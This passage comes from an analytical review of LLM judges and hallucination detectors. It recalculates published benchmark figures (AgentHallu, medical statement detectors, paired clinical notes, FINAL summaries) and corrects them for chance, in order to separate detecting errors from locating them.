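(443f + 250c) ÷ 693 = 70.6

The solution is f = 64% and c = 83%. The table shows the same calculation for six judges, as percentages. Only the column for all hallucinated runs contains published figures.

| Judge | Hallucinated runs flagged | Right step, among flagged runs | Right step, among all hallucinated runs | Clean runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 51 | 41.1 | 48 |
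| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 | 49 | 36.3 | 57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 58 | 35.0 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 46 | 33.4 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 51 | 32.7 | 83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 45 | 7.2 | 92 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5 by 8 points in the published step score, but the two judges named the right step equally often in the runs they flagged. Gemini's lead comes from flagging more runs. It also wrongly flagged about half of the clean runs, compared with about a sixth for GPT-5, and the step score doesn't penalize false alarms.

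Llama 3.3 70B located almost half of the errors it detected, but its published score of 7.2% is below the 8.7% that random guessing earns. It flagged few runs, probably those with the most obvious errors, which would also be easier to locate. The same may be true of GPT-5-mini, so the share of errors located among flagged runs isn't a fair way to rank judges either. A fairer comparison would have every judge locate errors in the same runs, all known to have failed, as CatchBench does.

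The size of the gap between detection and localization, and which model has the larger gap, depend on which of these columns a researcher uses. Subtracting the step score from the accuracy gives a gap of 38 points for GPT-5 and 28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both scores cover only hallucinated runs, the gap is 31 points for GPT-5 and 40 for Gemini. As a proportion, the gap is about the same for both judges, since each located about half of what it detected.

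Detection can also be weaker than localization. In the experiment by Selvam and Ghosh, judges compared answers with numbered source passages. GPT-5.4 flagged 78% of its own answers that had adopted the planted error, and it cited an altered passage in 94% of its flags on its own answers. Multiplying the two gives roughly 73%, and most of the shortfall comes from errors it didn't flag. For Gemini 3.5 Flash judging its own answers, the figures are 91%, 97% and 88%. A human reviewer checked 23 flags from all three judges on answers labelled as adopting the planted error, and found only one with the right verdict and the wrong reason. Choosing a passage that contradicts a claim is much easier than tracing an agent's mistake to its first step, so it isn't surprising that detection was the weaker part here.

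### Allowing for lucky guesses

A judge that guesses at random gets about half of AgentHallu's verdicts right (49.5%) but few of the steps (8.7%). A simple correction rescales each score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100%:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (100 − chance)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, this is (68.8 − 49.5) ÷ 50.5, or about 38%.

| Judge | Verdicts right | Steps right | Verdicts, corrected | Steps, corrected |
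|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 41.1 | 38 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 70.6 | 32.7 | 42 | 26 |

Gemini's gap between detection and localization falls from 28 points to 3, and GPT-5's falls from 38 to 16. Much of the original gap therefore exists because a yes-or-no answer is easier to guess than a step number.

The corrected scores depend on which guessing judge is used as the baseline, so they don't show that the two tasks are equally hard for Gemini. A judge that called every run hallucinated would get 63.9% of the verdicts right, since that is the share of hallucinated runs. If it also picked a step at random each time, it would find about 18% of the root steps. The random guesser finds only 8.7% because it flags only about half of the hallucinated runs. With the judge that flags every run as the baseline, Gemini's corrected scores are 14% for verdicts and 28% for steps, so it looks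 better at locating errors than at detecting them. GPT-5's corrected scores are 19% for verdicts and 18% for steps.

Both versions still compare different sets of runs. Every error the judge fails to detect lowers both scores, and the removal of easy runs from AgentHallu also affects them. The calculation is a good reason not to read 70.6 and 32.7 as measures of relative difficulty, but it can't be used to get a better measure.

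The correction can also change how two judges compare. Always answering "uncertain" gives an accuracy of 50 on HaluCheck's English passages, so the correction doubles Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy lead over GPT-5.4 to 27 points, close to its 30-point lead in span F1.

### Flagging a text but pointing to the wrong part

Some hallucination detectors split a text into small units and score each one. Their developers often call them explainable, assuming that the unit with the worst score contains the error. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption on their medical statements, each of which had one injected error. Their matching rule could score the error in 295 of these statements.

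The researchers compared four detectors, including their own, AdaTriple. It turns a statement into triples such as "bipolar, causes, diagnostic instability", the form in which a knowledge graph stores facts, and checks each one. A much simpler method splits the statement into clauses and compares each clause with the evidence, using a small model trained to recognize whether one text follows from another. SelfCheckGPT checks whole sentences for claims that disagree with other answers sampled from a model. The fourth detector is FAVA, the trained span marker that also appeared in SHAM-Bench.

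If a statement has four clauses and one is wrong, a random choice of clause is right 25% of the time. If the same statement has two sentences, a random choice of sentence is right 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract each detector's own chance level:

chance for one statement = units that overlap the error ÷ all units

lift = share of statements where the top-ranked unit overlaps the error − average chance

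The table gives percentages, with lift in percentage points. "Error within reach" is the share of statements in which at least one of the detector's units overlapped the error.

| Detector | Unit | Error within reach | Top choice right | Chance | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTriple | Triple | 59.3 | 39.3 | 36.0 | 3.3 |
| Clause check | Clause | 99.7 | 62.0 | 41.7 | 20.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Sentence | 100 | 81.4 | 68.7 | 12.6 |

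SelfCheckGPT's top choice was right most often, but most of that score comes from the length of its units. AdaTriple's lift of 3.3 points has a standard error of 2.8, so AdaTriple may be no better than chance. FAVA doesn't rank its marks, so its result isn't directly comparable with the other two. At least one of its marked spans overlapped the error in 55.3% of statements, compared with about 18.8% for random marking.

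Lift puts detectors with a high chance level at a disadvantage because they have less room to improve. SelfCheckGPT could gain at most 31 points, while the clause check could gain 58. The correction used for AgentHallu reverses their order, with SelfCheckGPT at about 40% and the clause check at 35%. AdaTriple is last by either method, with a corrected score of 5%.

Chen and colleagues attribute AdaTriple's failure to errors that it never turned into triples and so couldn't point to. For example, one injected error replaced the correct name with "Norway", and AdaTriple produced no triples from that statement.

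The reported figures suggest that AdaTriple also ranked its triples badly. In the 59.3% of statements where some triple overlapped the error, its top choice was right about 66% of the time (39.3 ÷ 59.3), while a random triple would have been right 61% of the time (36.0 ÷ 59.3). The clause check used the same small model to compare text with evidence, so that model probably isn't the cause. Some of the triples were nonsense, such as "strategy, examined by, pill", and gave the model little to check.

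AdaTriple's average F1 for detection was 0.609, second among five detectors and almost equal to SelfCheckGPT's 0.611. Someone choosing between the two on detection alone would have had no reason to expect that only one could locate errors.

This doesn't establish that AdaTriple detects hallucinations well, and it may be weak at both detection and localization. The detection scores come from five other sets of texts, not the 295 statements, and they belong to a version called AdaTriple+, which may differ from AdaTriple. The clause check has no detection score. An F1 of 0.609 is also unimpressive, because a detector that flags everything scores 0.667 when half the texts are hallucinated. Another detector in the comparison, HHEM, scored exactly 0.667 on three of the five datasets, so it may have flagged everything in them.

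The study also gave a language model judge a score of 0% for localization. It had asked the judge only for a verdict on the whole text, not for the location of any error, so the score doesn't measure whether language models can locate medical errors.

A judge may also be right that an answer is hallucinated when the error has no exact location. For the natural medical errors, an expert fully accepted only one of 18 proposed spans. One of the hallucinated answers reversed the source's conclusion by saying that the type of tibial component in a knee implant made no significant difference to alignment and that the femoral component was decisive. A judge could detect and explain this error perfectly and still have no single phrase to mark.

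### Quoting the right sentence and misjudging it

The opposite failure is to pick out the right sentence without being able to tell whether it is wrong. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) looked for this failure in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, using pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence. In their example, one note wrongly names *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection, and the other correctly names *Haemophilus influenzae*. The judge sees each note separately and must quote any wrong words, explain its reasoning, state its confidence and answer yes or no on whether the note contains an error.

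Fifteen open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters judged 680 pairs of notes from four test sets (two English, one Chinese and one Japanese). A model got credit for a pair only if it flagged the incorrect note and passed the correct one. Guessing at random on each note would earn credit for 25% of pairs.

Thirteen of the fifteen models averaged less than 25%. Qwen3-32B did best, with 28.0%, followed by UltraMedical 70B with 25.7%. Gemma 3 4B was last, with 4.6%. It flagged 94% of the wrong notes but passed only 7% of the correct ones.

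This behaviour doesn't show up in ordinary F1 scores. On MS-Test, the larger English set, the three models with the highest F1 (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B) had the three lowest pair scores, between 4.5% and 5.9%. A model that flagged every note would have an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data and a pair score of zero. The pair score can't exceed either the share of wrong notes flagged or the share of correct notes passed, so a strong tendency toward one answer limits it.

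Zhang and Beheshti describe the 13 models as falling below random discrimination, which is too harsh. A coin also gets both notes wrong in 25% of pairs, and the models did this much less often. The difference between the two outcomes follows from the scores for single notes:

pairs with both right − pairs with both wrong = wrong notes flagged + correct notes passed − 100

Qwen3-32B flagged 69.4% of the wrong notes and 48.6% of the correct ones, a difference of about 21 points. It judged both notes correctly in 28% of pairs, which implies that it judged both incorrectly in about 7%. When it gave the two notes in a pair different verdicts, it was therefore right about four times out of five. Its main problem was giving both notes the same verdict, which it did in roughly two-thirds of pairs.

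Zhang and Beheshti examined the words that models quoted in pairs where they had flagged both notes. On MS-Test, the quotation from the note with the error matched the erroneous sentence 69% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for a randomly chosen sentence. A different method of matching quotations to sentences gave 65 to 67%. In 38% of these pairs, the model quoted the relevant sentence from both notes. In the infection example, that would mean quoting the sentence about the bacterium from both notes and calling it wrong both times.

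Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can locate the relevant evidence but can't judge it. The models may instead be quoting whichever sentence stands out. The prompt told them to answer "no" unless they could quote the exact words that were wrong, so a model inclined to answer "yes" had to quote something. The sentence that gives the diagnosis or names the bacterium is an obvious choice. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that this may explain part of the result.

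The corrected notes provide a better baseline than a random sentence. If a model quotes a sentence only because it stands out, it should quote the corrected version just as often. Averaging the published figures for the 15 models gives:

| Test set | Quoted the erroneous sentence | Quoted the corrected sentence | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedErrBench, English | 87% | 82% | 9.3% |
| MedErrBench, Chinese | 70% | 64% | 27.7% |
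| MedRECT, Japanese | 42% | 26% | 10.1% |

On the English set, where the models seemed to locate errors best, they quoted the corrected sentence almost as often as the wrong one, so most of that 87% probably reflects which sentence stood out. The difference is larger in Japanese, and on MS-Test, Gemma 3 27B quoted the erroneous sentence in 76% of its pairs and the corrected one in 44%. In these cases the models evidently noticed something about the error itself, but not enough to change their verdict.

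These percentages also exclude every error that a model failed to flag and every pair it judged correctly, so they don't measure how well the models locate errors overall. A doctor reviewing the notes could use a quotation from one of these models to decide which sentence to check, but it would be only weak evidence that the sentence is wrong.

The verdicts also depended on things that had little to do with the error. Llama 3.1 70B's pair score on MedErrBench's English notes ranged from 9.0% to 45.2%, depending on which of two prompts the researchers used and how they sampled its answers. Qwen3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones.

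GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, got 42.3% of the MS-Test pairs right, while the best open model got 24.3%. This result comes from only two runs on one test set, but it suggests that the failure is much less severe in stronger models.

### Asking for every error instead of a verdict

The form of the question may matter if a judge's tendency to say "yes" affects its verdict so much. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tried two ways of getting a yes-or-no verdict from their four 2024 models on the summaries in FINAL. In one, they asked the model directly whether the summary was consistent with its source. In the other, they asked it to list every error and counted the summary as inconsistent if it listed any. They had the model reason step by step in both.

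The models' verdicts had a higher F1 when they also had to list the errors, even though that is the harder task. When asked only for a verdict, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed many more inconsistent summaries. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to find every error makes a model examine the text more thoroughly.

That may be right, but a model can also score well on this benchmark by flagging readily. About 80% of FINAL's summaries contain an error, so a judge that flagged all of them would have an F1 of 0.89. Some of the improvement could therefore come from flagging more summaries rather than reading them more closely. A test with equal numbers of clean and faulty summaries, or with pairs like those in the clinical study, would distinguish the two explanations.

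The researchers also tested whether asking for a verdict first helps. The model decided whether a summary was consistent and listed errors only if it answered no. In principle, this should prevent false alarms on consistent summaries without losing any real errors. The table shows averages for the four models, including versions in which the verdict came from the gold labels or from TrueTeacher, a model trained to judge consistency.

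| First step | Share of errors found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| The model's own verdict | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| TrueTeacher's verdict | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The correct verdict | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Filtering out the summaries that the model judged consistent lowered the share of errors it found from 0.57 to 0.42. The model missed about a quarter of the errors it would otherwise have found, because it no longer looked for errors in those summaries. The filter raised precision, but not by enough to compensate.

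With correct verdicts, detection was perfect, but the models still found only 57% of the errors. Telling them outright that a summary contained errors raised that share only to 58% and lowered precision from 0.72 to 0.67. Correct verdicts did little to improve localization in these models, although wrong ones could make it worse.

Some faults are easier to find by judging a whole text at once than by checking it piece by piece. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) compared the two methods on the work of research agents, using GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Checking individual steps or passages worked better for faults confined to one place, such as missing evidence or an agent that had stopped making progress. Judging the whole record worked better for faults that depend on context, such as a report that had drifted away from the question. Every sentence in such a report might be accurate and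 properly sourced, so a judge that checked them one at a time would find nothing to mark.
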